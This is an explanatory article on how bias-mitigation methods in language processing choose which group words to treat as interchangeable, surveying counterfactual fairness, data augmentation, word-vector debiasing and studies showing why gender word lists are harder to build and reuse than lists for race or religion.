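# Choosing which words a bias-mitigation method treats as interchangeable, and why the choice is hard for gender

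## What does it mean for a method to treat words as interchangeable?

In language processing, bias mitigation means changing a model or its training data so that the model treats social groups more alike. Many methods start from a list of words that name or mark a group, such as "she" and "he" or "Muslim" and "Christian", and train the model to behave the same way when one of these words replaces another. Someone has to decide which words go on the list and which can replace which, and this is harder than it may seem for gender.

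Toxicity classifiers show what the lists are for. They estimate how likely people are to find a comment rude or disrespectful enough to leave the discussion. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) reported that one classifier gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02. "Some people are Muslim" got 0.46 and "Some people are Christian" got 0.04. All four sentences are harmless, but "gay" appears relatively often in training comments that human raters marked as toxic, and the classifier had learned to treat the word itself as evidence of toxicity.

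Garg and colleagues turned the complaint into a checkable condition. Here $x$ is a text, $f(x)$ is the classifier's score, and $\mathcal{A}$ is a set of protected terms, the words that name or mark a group (which Garg and colleagues call "identity tokens"). For two terms $a$ and $a'$ in $\mathcal{A}$, the function $\Phi_{a,a'}(x)$ replaces every $a$ in the text with $a'$ and every $a'$ with $a$. It returns nothing if neither term occurs. The collection $\Phi_{\mathcal{A}}(x)$ contains the swapped versions of $x$ for every pair of different terms in $\mathcal{A}$.

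A classifier satisfies *counterfactual token fairness*, with tolerance $\epsilon$, if

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every text } x \text{ and every } x' \in \Phi_{\mathcal{A}}(x).$$

The number of comparisons grows quickly. Garg and colleagues trained with 35 terms, so a comment containing one term has 34 swapped versions, and a comment containing two different terms has 67. Their classifier fails the condition at any tolerance below 0.96 on the "gay" and "straight" sentences alone. The average difference in score between short non-toxic comments and all their swapped versions was 0.140.

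The condition applies to whatever words are in $\mathcal{A}$, whether or not they have anything to do with people or prejudice. If $\mathcal{A}$ holds only "gay" and "straight", a classifier can pass by scoring "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" at 0.1, even if it scores "Some people are Muslim" at 0.99. Including words that don't belong also causes problems. If "nurse" and "surgeon" are in the set, the condition requires equal scores when one is swapped for the other, whether or not anyone meant to protect professions. Garg and colleagues give "American" for "Asian" as an example of a substitution. These are not two values of one attribute, since a person can be both, but the formula treats them the same way. Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, made the general point that tests built on word lists can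 miss problems the makers of the list had not thought of.

For a model that writes text, identical output would be the wrong thing to ask. Bouchard (2024), in *Bring Your Own Prompts*, gives the example of two prompts, "What did he do next" and "What did she do next", with the answers "then he drove his car to work" and "then she drove her car to work". These ought to count as the same answer, so Bouchard recommends masking the gendered words before comparing. Basu, Sattigeri and colleagues (2022), in *Equi-Tuning*, put the requirement as an equation. If $g$ is the swap, $X_1$ the prompt and $X_2$ the continuation, then

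$$P(gX_2 \mid gX_1) = P(X_2 \mid X_1).$$

"Dad" must be as probable after "he is a" as "mom" is after "she is a". The list now pairs words in the output ("dad" and "mom") as well as in the input ("he" and "she").

*EQUITRIAGE (2026)* applies this test to language models that sort emergency patients by urgency. It changes the patient's gender and first name but keeps the complaint, vital signs and medical history fixed.

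### What methods do with the list

*Blindness* replaces every protected term with one placeholder. All swapped versions of a text then become identical, so the difference in score is exactly zero. However, the classifier can no longer tell the groups apart even where it should. In the experiments of Garg and colleagues, the "gay" and "straight" sentences both scored 0.61, which makes a harmless remark about straight people look far more toxic than before. Blindness also leaves the surrounding words unchanged, so "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple" still differ after the replacement, and the last word reveals the group. Current software still offers the procedure. CVS Health's documentation for LangFair, the testing library that Bouchard describes, includes a function that neutralises gender and race words.

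*Counterfactual data augmentation* (CDA) leaves the original texts as they are and adds swapped copies to the training data. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, defined it for a dataset $D$ of texts $x$ with correct answers $y$. Given a swap $c$, the new dataset is

$$D \cup \{(c(x), y)\}_{(x,y) \in D}.$$

The answer $y$ stays the same. One of their tasks was coreference resolution, working out which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing. In "The doctor ran because he is late", "he" refers to the doctor. The swapped copy has "she", which still refers to the doctor. In one coreference system, CDA cut their measure of occupational gender bias by 66% without reducing accuracy. It did much less for the toxicity classifier, where the average difference only fell from 0.140 to 0.127. One likely reason is that training never compares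 a text with its copy; the model just sees more examples.

Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, distinguish two-sided CDA, which trains on both the original text and the swapped copy, from one-sided CDA, which trains on the copy alone. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, in *It’s All in the Name*, swap each document with probability one half and add no copies, because duplication gives the text unusual statistics, with almost every word appearing an even number of times.

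*Counterfactual logit pairing* makes the comparison that CDA leaves out. A logit is the raw score $g(x)$ that a classifier computes before squeezing it into the range from 0 to 1 (this $g$ has nothing to do with the swap in Basu and colleagues' equation). Garg and colleagues added a penalty to the ordinary training loss $J$ for any difference in logits between a text and its swapped versions:

$$\sum_{x} J(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{x} \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{x' \sim \mathrm{Unif}[\Phi(x)]} |g(x) - g(x')|$$

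In practice, Garg and colleagues drew one swapped version at random for each text. The weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily training penalizes a difference in score between the two versions. At 0.05 the average difference was 0.071, at 1 it was 0.007 and at 5 it was 0.002, with the "gay" and "straight" sentences both at 0.14. Overall accuracy hardly changed, although the models with the smallest differences missed more of the toxic comments that mention a group. They also looked at how the trained classifier represented the protected terms. On a scale where 1 means that two words' vectors point the same way, the average similarity between terms had risen from 0.25 to 0.87, so the classifier represented them almost as synonyms. TensorFlow's *Creating a custom Counterfactual Logit Pairing Dataset* lets the user choose the words by supplying either a list of terms to remove or a function that replaces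 them.

*Word-vector debiasing* is older and changes the representation directly. A word vector is a list of numbers that a program learns for each word from the contexts in which the word occurs. As Hall Maudslay and colleagues describe it, the 2016 method of Bolukbasi and colleagues first takes ten pairs such as "man" and "woman" and finds the direction along which the members of the pairs differ most. If $b$ is that direction, with length 1, the method then neutralises every gender-neutral word, such as "nurse", by replacing its vector $v$ with $v - (v \cdot b)\,b$, which has no component along $b$. The last step, equalising, adjusts 52 pairs so that the two words in each, such as "mother" and "father", are equally far from every neutral word. The method also needs 218 seed words, from which a classifier works out which other words are gendered by definition and so should not be neutralised.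 Any of these three lists could contain errors. The procedure can also badly damage a model that has already adapted to its vectors. When Lu and colleagues applied it to a small language model after training, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, rose from 83 to 1,128.

### Pools and tables of pairs

During training, Garg and colleagues replaced each protected term with another chosen at random from their list, so any term could replace any other. This works well enough for the template "Some people are ...", since "gay", "straight", "Jewish" and "Muslim" all fit.

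Suppose a pool holds "mother", "father", "she" and "he". In the constructed example "My mother said she was tired", replacing "mother" with "he" gives the ungrammatical "My he said she was tired". To prevent this, a method can use a table of pairs that allows "mother" to be exchanged only with "father", and "she" only with "he". The word paired with a protected term in the table is its counterpart.

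Gender needs a table of word pairs because English marks gender on words that also carry other information. "Mother" means a female parent, "queen" means a female monarch, and "she" is the subject form of a pronoun. A useful swap changes the gender but keeps the rest of the meaning and the grammar. Bare group labels can be pooled with less loss because they carry little meaning beyond the group. Basu and colleagues used one pair for race ("Black" and "White"), one for sexual orientation ("gay" and "straight"), and a longer set for gender. Hall Maudslay and colleagues count 124 pairs in the dictionary that Lu and colleagues compiled, from "he" and "she" to "milkman" and "milkmaid".

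An intermediate option is to pick a random word from the other group's list but require the same part of speech, so that a noun replaces a noun and an adjective replaces an adjective. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, built a baseline that does this from the common features of earlier CDA methods. A human rater judged 40% of its decisions correct for gender, 23% for age and 6% for religion, on samples of 100 sentences. With a large language model choosing most of the replacements and checking the results, the figures rose to 77%, 78% and 46%. Part of that gain comes from skipping sentences with political or historical content, since the improved version gets credit for correctly leaving a sentence alone. Still, the baseline's poor score for gender suggests that matching the part of speech does not make up for a missing table. Its even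 lower score for religion is a reason to be cautious about using pools outside gender. Görge and colleagues say this is because writers seldom mention religion unless it matters to the sentence, so a random replacement clashes with the rest.

Newer methods still use the table. Parihar and colleagues first flip gender words using a list from earlier work, then have a language model rewrite the sentence with more context.

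### Swapping back

A swap is reversible if applying it twice returns the original text, so that $c(c(x)) = x$. Exchanging two words in both directions is reversible. But if a method only replaces "king" with "queen", then "the king and the queen" becomes "the queen and the queen", and the original cannot be recovered. For a whole table of word pairs to be reversible, each word must appear in it only once, so that its counterpart always maps back to it.

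Basu and colleagues express this in the language of group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. With two social groups there are two operations, $e$, which changes nothing, and the swap $g$, and the rule is $g \cdot g = e$. Their method depends on it. It runs the model on the text and on the swapped text, swaps the second output back, and averages the two:

$$M_G(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[M(x) + g^{-1}M(gx)\right]$$

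The average is defined only if each word swap $g$ has an inverse, $g^{-1}$. The word list therefore includes only one-to-one pairs, and it leaves out "his" and "him" because both become "her".

CDA raises no error when its table breaks the rule, which makes the fault easier to miss. The list of gendered terms in *GKnow (2026)* pairs both "friar" and "monk" with "nun". If someone used that row for swapping and mapped "nun" to "monk", "friar" would become "nun", and a second swap would turn it into "monk". In the augmented data, "monk" would appear in all the sentences that originally had "nun", but "friar" would appear only in its original sentences, so training would not weaken its existing associations. Translating a list can create the same problem. *From Measurement to Mitigation (2025)*, a study of Maltese, omitted some pairs because two English words had the same translation ("tfajla"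 for both "gal" and "chick"), and ended with 193 pairs.

Dropping "her" from an English word list would be a serious loss, but part-of-speech tagging offers a way to keep it. Hall Maudslay and colleagues give the example "her teacher was proud of her", which should become "his teacher was proud of him". A program that labels each word's grammatical role can tell the possessive "her" from the object "her". The table can then list them as separate entries, each with its own masculine counterpart, so that both swaps can be reversed.

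Coreference can cause errors even when the table of word pairs is sound. If a text refers to the same person as Elizabeth, "she" and "the queen", those expressions form a coreference chain, and swapping by the table yields Elizabeth, "he" and "the king". To avoid this mismatch, Lu and colleagues did not swap gendered words whose chain contained a proper noun. In a relaxed version of their method, Basu and colleagues excluded "he", "she", "his", "her" and "him" from the swap, reasoning that pronouns have complicated ties to nouns. *Efficient Equivariant Transfer Learning from Pretrained Models (2023)* also names coreference as a problem that the relaxed version avoids. But under that rule, "The man lost his keys" (a constructed example) becomes "The woman lost his keys", which is reversible but makes the keys seem to belong to someone else.

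## Where do the lists come from, and how much does the choice matter?

Researchers who need a list of gender words often take one from an earlier paper. Some lists still in use date from 2016 and 2018. Their authors wrote them to repair particular word vectors or to swap words in a particular corpus, and other researchers have since applied them to different models and kinds of text.

### The word sets of 2016

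Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, derived their gender direction from ten word pairs: she/he, her/his, woman/man, Mary/John, herself/himself, daughter/son, mother/father, gal/guy, girl/boy and female/male. A single pair would be unreliable because words have other uses. "Man", for example, is also a verb and is used in exclamations.

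They tested the pairs on words that crowd workers (people paid to do small online tasks) had suggested as male or female by definition, and on others that the workers considered male or female by stereotype. A pair classified a word correctly if the word's vector was closer to the pair's member of the right gender. "Daughter" and "son" classified 93% of the definitional words and 91% of the stereotyped ones correctly. For "Mary" and "John", the figures were 75% and 87%, so the two names seem to reflect stereotype more than definition.

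To combine the pairs, let $d_i$ be the difference between the two vectors in pair $i$. The gender direction is the vector $b$ of length 1 that makes this fraction as large as possible:

$$\frac{\sum_i (d_i \cdot b)^2}{\sum_i \lVert d_i \rVert^2}$$

The fraction is how much of the variation among the pairs one direction explains. It would be 100% if all ten differences were parallel. It was about 60% in the Google News vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues used, and a little over 40% in the vectors that Hall Maudslay and colleagues built from Wikipedia and from a large news corpus called Gigaword. So the same ten pairs describe gender less well in some texts than in others.

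To choose the 218 seed words, Bolukbasi and colleagues took 26,377 frequent words and phrases, kept those whose definition in WordNet, a lexical database, contained a word such as "female", "man" or "sister", and then went through the results by hand. They dropped "mating", whose definition mentions a male and a female although the word applies to neither in particular. They also dropped "vest", which WordNet defines as a men's undergarment, because they had web search in mind and preferred to treat doubtful words as neutral. They kept "lion", "viagra", "feminism" and "barbershop". They called the selection subjective and recommended adapting it to each application.

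A classifier then extended the 218 words to 6,449 out of the 3 million in the full vocabulary, and the method neutralised everything else. The classifier's accuracy was above 99%, but fewer than 1% of the words it learned from were gendered, so a program that labelled every word neutral would have done nearly as well. Its F-score, which counts both missed words and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.63. *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (2019) points out that a stereotyped word keeps its bias if the classifier mistakes it for one that is gendered by definition. The size of the extended list also depends on the corpus. Hall Maudslay and colleagues followed the same procedure and got 2,141 gendered words from Gigaword and 7,146 from Wikipedia.

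The last set, the 52 pairs to equalise, is used to remove differences that the gender direction does not capture. In the original vectors, for example, "babysit" was much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather". But equalising a pair also removes any legitimate difference between the two words. As Bolukbasi and colleagues note, people "grandfather" a regulation but never "grandmother" one, and a model that predicts text should reflect this.

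### Two lists from 2018

Jieyu Zhao and two different groups of co-authors built gender lists in 2018, one for swapping words and one for word vectors. For *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) needed a replacement for each gendered word. They took phrases from part of OntoNotes, a corpus annotated for coreference, and replaced the names with codes. Five crowd workers labelled each phrase as indicating a man, a woman or neither, and rewrote the gendered ones for the other gender. A program then compared the original and rewritten phrases and extracted rules such as "mother" to "father" and "Mr." to "Mrs.". Where workers disagreed, the researchers used the most frequent answer, except for "her", which the program resolved by part of speech.

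This procedure records how several people would change a phrase, which a dictionary does not, but it gives no rule for a word that never occurs in the sample. The swaps worked on the coreference system that Zhao and colleagues most wanted to fix. Its accuracy score was 27.2 points higher on sentences that fit occupational stereotypes than on sentences that go against them. The gap fell to 2.1 points after they retrained the system on the swapped text, with names removed and with vectors debiased by the 2016 method. That result depends on two term lists, the new one and the older one used to debias the vectors.

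Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, used WordNet definitions to sort a vocabulary into male, female and neutral words. They then trained new vectors, called GN-GloVe, to keep gender in one dimension and out of the others. One of their tests helps show how much it matters whether a pair is on the list. The program is given four word pairs, such as "waiter" and "waitress", "doctor" and "nurse", "dog" and "cat", and "cup" and "lid", and must pick the one related in the same way as "he" and "she". GN-GloVe was right in 97.7% of 440 cases and ordinary vectors in 80.2%. In the 40 cases built from two gender pairs that training had not used, the figures were 75% and 57.5%. GN-GloVe's lead was 17.5 points both times, so the training seems to have carried over to pairs outside the list, though two pairs are too few to be strong evidence.

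### Reuse up to 2026

In February 2026, Parihar and colleagues took the gender words for their augmentation method from the GN-GloVe paper, which was more than seven years old. They also used about 200 male and female words from that paper to measure one of their results, counting how many of GPT-2's 20 most probable next words were gendered. The most common count of male words rose from 7 before mitigation to 8 after, and the most common count of female words fell from 13 to 12.

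When the same list is used to swap words and to measure bias, any bias attached to a gendered word missing from the list goes unnoticed, because the method does not swap the word and the measurement does not count it. Parihar and colleagues also used benchmarks that come with their own test sentences and do not have this weakness.

In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) examined how common this borrowing is, using 178 seed sets from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. A seed set is a list of words that stands for a concept, such as women, unpleasantness or domestic work, when researchers measure how closely a corpus associates one concept with another. Seven of the 18 papers reused sets from earlier bias research, most often from Bolukbasi and colleagues or from a 2017 paper by Caliskan and colleagues.

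| Where the words came from | Papers (of 18) | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The corpus under study | 7 | Unsuitable words slip in if nobody checks the output |
| Earlier bias research | 7 | Words may have other meanings or frequencies in the new corpus |
| Psychology and other social sciences | 6 | A famous source may take the place of a check |
| The researchers' own choice | 5 | The researchers' own biases enter the list |
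| Dictionaries and similar resources | 3 | Earlier checks may not hold for a new kind of text |
| Crowd workers | 2 | Popular stereotypes enter the list |
| Government population data | 2 | The data are mostly from the United States and define groups crudely |

The counts add up to more than 18 because some papers combined several sources. Antoniak and Mimno had trouble finding some of the words. Some were in program code, they could not find one of the lists in full, and in more than one case two descriptions of the same project contradicted each other.

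Some lists also included words that would skew the result. One list for domestic work included "mom" and "mum", so a researcher who used it to test whether a corpus links women with housework would find a link partly because the list already includes words for women. Two other lists, drawn from US population data, were supposed to represent Black and white Americans by surname, but 19 of the 20 names were the same in both.

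### Different lists, different answers

To test whether such choices change a result, Antoniak and Mimno imagined a scholar asking whether book reviews portray women more negatively in one genre than in another. They trained word vectors on 197,000 reviews of romance novels and on 136,000 reviews of history books and biographies, repeating the training on 20 random resamples of each collection. They then measured how close the female words in each of six published lists were to a set of unpleasant words.

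All six lists gave similar results for the romance reviews. But with some lists history and biography looked the same, and with others they looked clearly different, so the scholar's conclusion would have depended on which paper the list came from. Antoniak and Mimno found similar variation in the large Google News vectors, so the small size of the review collections cannot fully explain it.

Two of the six lists came from the GN-GloVe paper. One of these contains occupations stereotyped as female, such as "nanny" and "receptionist", so it would not be surprising if it gave different results. The other five lists contain words for women, but of different kinds. The list from Bolukbasi and colleagues has "she", "mother" and "Mary", while the second GN-GloVe list has "nun", "heroine" and "businesswoman". These lists could also give different results, since the texts in a corpus can easily describe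 heroines more favorably than mothers.

### The same words in different pairs

Antoniak and Mimno also kept the words the same and changed only how they were paired. They took the ten pairs of Bolukbasi and colleagues, shuffled the female words and the male words, and recomputed the gender direction on vectors from *New York Times* articles. "Herself" was now paired with "man" and "daughter" with "he", but every pair still had one female word and one male word.

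With the original pairs, one direction explained far more of the variation than any other. With the shuffled pairs, no direction stood out. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that a word's vector is the sum of a part for gender, $F$ or $M$, and a part $r$ for everything else the word means. For a matched pair the other part cancels:

$$(r_{\text{parent}} + F) - (r_{\text{parent}} + M) = F - M$$

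For "herself" and "man" it does not:

$$(r_{\text{reflexive}} + F) - (r_{\text{adult}} + M) = (F - M) + (r_{\text{reflexive}} - r_{\text{adult}})$$

Each mismatched pair adds a different remainder, and the remainders can drown out the gender difference that all the pairs share. The words at the two ends of the direction show the effect. With the original pairs, "herself", "she" and "pregnant" lay at one end and "his", "himself" and "baseball" at the other. After shuffling, "mother" and "father" were at the same end. (The presence of "baseball" shows that even the good direction picks up what the newspaper wrote about men in the spring of 2016.)

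For social class, the result was the opposite. Shuffling the original pairs, which included "rich" and "poor", "luxury" and "cheap", and "opulent" and "needy", produced a direction that explained more of the variation than before. Shuffling may have done less harm here because the original pairs were poorly matched. For example, "luxury" is a noun and "cheap" is usually an adjective. The result also shows that a high share of explained variation doesn't prove that a list is good. It means that the differences between paired words point the same way, but that direction may reflect something other than class.

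Shuffling lists of personal names made no significant difference, perhaps because names, like bare group labels, carry little meaning beyond the group.

### What the 2022 reproduction confirmed

In *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues repeated Antoniak and Mimno's study. The original seed sets were public but the code was not, so the team rewrote the code from the paper's description and asked Antoniak about missing details. They also checked the 18 papers and confirmed the table of sources.

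The main findings held. Lists of female words from different papers again produced different results, and shuffling the gender pairs again gave a direction that did not cleanly separate female words from male ones. This time "mother" and "boyfriend" fell at the same end. As in the original study, some shuffled sets explained more variation than the ordered ones.

Antoniak and Mimno reported that a direction explains less when the two lists are similar in meaning. They showed this for Wikipedia text and wrote that the trends in their other corpora were similar. In the reproduction, the relationship held for Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, but it was almost absent or slightly reversed in the book reviews. A check on one corpus is therefore weak evidence that a list will work on another.

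Both studies used word lists to measure bias, and both used older word vectors, which give each word a single vector regardless of context. Antoniak and Mimno expected their results to extend to newer models but did not test this. Hall Maudslay and colleagues come closer to showing how a list affects mitigation. They ran a version of the 2016 debiasing method twice, the second time with 5,000 paired first names added to the words to equalise. They measured how strongly the vectors associated men with science and women with the arts, on a scale where 0 means no association. Adding the names changed the figure from 1.24 to −0.42 in the Wikipedia vectors, a weaker association in the opposite direction, but strengthened the association in the Gigaword vectors, from 0.30 to 0.54.

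### The case for reuse, and a way to check it

The best argument for keeping an old list is that it makes results comparable. If two studies use different words, a difference between their results may come from the words. Parihar and colleagues avoid this problem in their comparison because their method starts with the output of ordinary CDA, so a better result must come from the steps they added. Reuse also means people have tried the words on many corpora, as Antoniak and Mimno acknowledge.

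When Hall Maudslay and colleagues compared CDA with vector debiasing, they instead gave each method its original list, assuming it would work best that way. This is fair to the methods, but it means that CDA used the 124 pairs of Lu and colleagues while vector debiasing used the three word sets of 2016. The results therefore cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of the list.

Using the same list makes studies easier to compare, but two studies can agree because they share a mistake in that list. A researcher can keep the comparability and reduce this risk by reporting results for the inherited list and then repeating the analysis with other words. Antoniak and Mimno recommend such comparisons and found that they are rare.

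In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (May 2026) tested four models that take both images and text on pictures of workers whose gender was impossible to see. For each patch of an image, they took the model's internal vector, found the nearest words in a list of male and female terms, and calculated which gender was in the majority. For florists, the models' middle layers leaned female, but when the models had to guess the gender, they answered "male" for 82% to 88% of the pictures.

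The score depends directly on the word list, so Marin-Llobet and colleagues say they repeated the analysis with two others. One has 28 words for each gender, made up of kinship words, other nouns and pronouns. The other has only first names, about a hundred for each gender. The names are a demanding test because they share no words with the main list as printed. However, the paper prints the two alternative lists but reports no results for them, so readers cannot tell what changed.

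When Marin-Llobet and colleagues assigned the male and female labels to the words at random, 98% of the signal disappeared. This shows that the labels matter, but not that other words would give the same result. They also compared the score with a classifier that used no word list, only images in which gender was visible. The two agreed moderately (a correlation of 0.52, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

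Even the main list's contents are in some doubt, because the description of the method mentions names but the printed list has none. The printed list has 21 words for each gender, and the female column includes "pregnant", which has no equivalent in the male column. Text about nurses and preschool teachers may often mention pregnancy and children, so results for the other two lists, neither of which contains "pregnant", would have been particularly useful.

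## Is gender harder to list than race, religion or sexual orientation?

Published term lists usually have far more entries for gender than for any other category. *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models* (Xie and Lukasiewicz, 2023) uses lists for gender, religion and race from earlier work to test whether CDA helps equally with each. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (Lohia, 2022) compiles lists for six categories, including age and disability. *FineDeb* (Saravanan, Mullick and colleagues, 2023) aims to cover more groups than the usual two or three. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) swaps only gender and race words when training a model to answer different people equally well.

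| List | Gender | Religion | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and Lukasiewicz | 56 pairs, such as he/she, uncle/aunt, mr./mrs. and policeman/policewoman | 6 triples, such as jewish/christian/muslim and torah/bible/quran | 6 triples, such as black/white/asian and africa/europe/asia |
| Lohia | 165 replacements | 54 words | 9 words |
| Saravanan and colleagues | 158 pairs | 32 sets of seven | 10 sets of five |
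| Demir and colleagues | A fixed list, with extra rules for pronouns | None | "black" and "white" |

The 56 gender pairs consist of 4 pairs of pronouns, 18 for family and marriage, 10 for titles and ranks, 10 for occupations, and 14 general words such as "boy" and "girl". Three of the six religion triples name believers or their faith, and the others name a holy book, a building and a member of the clergy. Of the six race triples, three contain labels and three contain places.

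The place names are a crude substitute for race. In a constructed example, "The river flows through Africa" becomes "The river flows through Europe", which changes the geography but not anyone's race. Researchers still use them. *GRADIEND* (2025) treats Asia, Africa and Europe as words for Asian, Black and white people, and *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space* (2025) reprints all six race triples. *Multiple-Debias* (2026) pairs "African" with "European" and machine-translates its English list into Chinese, Japanese, German and Spanish.

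Even a short list can break the rule that each word should have one counterpart. The religion triples follow it, with 18 different words in 18 places, so each word has exactly one counterpart in each of the other two religions. The race triples fill 18 places with only 10 words. "Asian" appears opposite "black" in two triples and opposite "african" in another, so a program that replaces "asian" has to choose between them.

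### More groups, fewer kinds of word

Saravanan and colleagues divide gender into 2 groups, race into 5 and religion into 7. With $k$ groups there are

$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

pairs of groups to compare, which comes to 1 for gender, 10 for race and 21 for religion. Multiplying by the number of sets gives 158 possible word exchanges for gender, 100 for race and 672 for religion. Gender has the most rows, but someone who wanted to check every exchange would spend most of the time on religion.

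Many of those exchanges are doubtful. The race sets include "dark-skin", "light-skin", "white-latino", "gray-skin" and "reddish-brown", with "gray-skin" standing for Asian people. One religion set groups Mohammed and Jesus with Malachi, a minor Hebrew prophet, and Ramakrishna, a nineteenth-century Hindu mystic. Another groups Mohammed and Jesus with Moses and Krishna. The gender list also has odd entries, such as "busboy" and "busgirl", but the intended meaning of "busgirl" is clear.

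The number of groups also depends on who draws up the list. Gender has only one pair of groups here because Saravanan and colleagues included only men and women, citing a lack of data on other genders.

### What English does with gender

A third-person singular pronoun in English usually reveals a person's gender, and no English pronoun reveals race or religion. A biography of a chemist may never mention her faith, but it will probably call her "she" in every paragraph. A gender list therefore has to include some of the most common English words, including "her", which can correspond to either "him" or "his". A mistake in one of those entries affects far more sentences than a mistake in the entry for "synagogue".

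Gender is also built into words for relatives and jobs. English has "aunt" and "policewoman" but no single word for a Christian aunt or an Asian police officer. For race and religion, writers normally add an adjective to an ordinary noun, so one entry for the adjective covers every noun. (Words for clergy, such as "rabbi" and "imam", are an exception.) Gender needs a separate entry for each noun that marks it, and it's hard to know when the list is complete. Görge and colleagues generated a new gender list and had people check it, which left 142 pairs. The checked list contained 46 female and 47 male words that their reference list lacked, but it missed some that the reference list had.

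The third reason is how people use the words. "Woman" is the ordinary English noun for an adult female, so someone who says "I can't stand that woman" (a constructed example) may dislike her for reasons unrelated to her sex. Someone who says "I can't stand that Muslim" could have said "man" or "woman" but chose to mention religion. A gender word may therefore give a model much weaker evidence of what a sentence is about than a religious label does.

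### The same sentence about seven groups

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, reported evidence that language models respond to this difference. From HateCheck, a collection of test sentences for hate speech detectors, they selected the 421 templates (325 hateful, 96 not) that exist in the same form for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Four models (DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash) labelled every sentence and gave a short reason.

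For each group $g$, Wang and Song compared a model's errors with its errors on the same templates about the other six groups. Let $e_{tg}$ be 1 if the model is wrong about template $t$ when it mentions group $g$, and 0 if it is right. Over a set of templates $T$, the excess error is

$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \left( e_{tg} - \frac{1}{6} \sum_{h \neq g} e_{th} \right).$$

Since every group appears in the same templates, a group cannot get a worse result merely because its sentences were harder.

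All four models scored well overall, with balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences) between 95% and 97%. But Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek, 1.6 for GLM and 0.6 for MiniMax, the last too small to distinguish from zero. The only other clear gap was 2.9 points for immigrants, in Hy4.

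The models' explanations changed with the group. When a template ended in "women like you", Hy4 described personal dislike of one individual. When it ended in "trans people like you", Hy4 described hostility to a group and called the sentence hate speech. Hy4 missed the sentence about women but got the other groups right in 30 templates. In 22 of these, its explanation treated the sentence about women as personal or denied that it attacked a group, but cited the protected group in at least one of the other versions. DeepSeek did the same in 9 of 16 templates.

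One possible explanation is that the models did not know that sex counted as a protected characteristic. Wang and Song tested this by adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex, to the prompt. Hy4's gap for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition may have helped a little, but both gaps remained clearly above zero. DeepSeek still described a threat to murder "that woman" as aimed at an individual, although it labelled the same threat as hate speech for the other six groups.

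The definition did change Hy4's results for immigrants. It does not mention immigration status, and Hy4's gap for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, with the model sometimes giving their absence from the list as a reason. Hy4 could therefore apply the definition to exclude a group, but it still treated attacks on women as personal. This suggests that its errors on women come more from how it interprets the sentence than from missing information about which groups are protected.

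No model had a clear gap for trans people, although HateCheck's definition protects them on grounds of gender identity. The problem therefore seems to concern the everyday word "woman", or attitudes towards women, rather than every word connected with gender. Wang and Song did not measure how often each word refers to a single person in ordinary text, and a model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer. Another possible cause is that the human labels in the training data treated abuse of women more leniently. Wang and Song note that researchers found a similar weakness in 2021 in older classifiers trained on such labels. All four models came from Chinese companies, and the sentences were short English templates.

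The seven groups do not include men, so the study provides no direct evidence about swapping "woman" with "man". It is relevant to the pools that Garg and colleagues used, in which any protected term could replace any other. Replacing "woman" with "Muslim" changes both which group the sentence mentions and how prominent that group is. A table that keeps gender separate from other categories avoids this problem, because "man" is as ordinary a noun as "woman".

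### Why race may be harder

A list with only "black" and "white" is easy to write because it leaves out most of the ways text conveys race. A surname, a neighbourhood or a dialect can suggest race without a racial label. Wang and Song cite earlier findings that toxicity classifiers flag African American English too often. A list of racial labels can't correct this, because a comment in that dialect may contain no word on the list.

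Demir and colleagues needed only two words, "black" and "white", because they controlled the prompts. If a prompt mentioned a person but not the person's race, they had a language model add it, producing one version with each word. Their procedure leaves names and other indirect clues unchanged.

Race had about as large an effect as gender, even though its word list was small. Demir and colleagues tested a reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during training, on answers that contained no gender or race words to swap. The same answer scored higher under the white version of the prompt than under the black version in 69% of comparisons, and higher under the male version than under the female version in 74%. The average score difference was 0.243 for race and 0.236 for gender.

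"Black" and "white" are also colours, so Demir and colleagues had to exempt phrases such as "Black Friday", "White House" and "white wine", and there will always be more to find. "She" almost never causes this kind of false match.

Gupta, Dhamala and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal*, tried to catch more references to race. They built a mapping among four American groups from racial labels, colour words, countries, first names and surnames. When a word had many replacements, the program picked one at random. In their example, a sentence about "Vazquez and Maritza" becomes one about "Banks and Maritza". The swap changes the surname but not the first name, which is also a clue to race.

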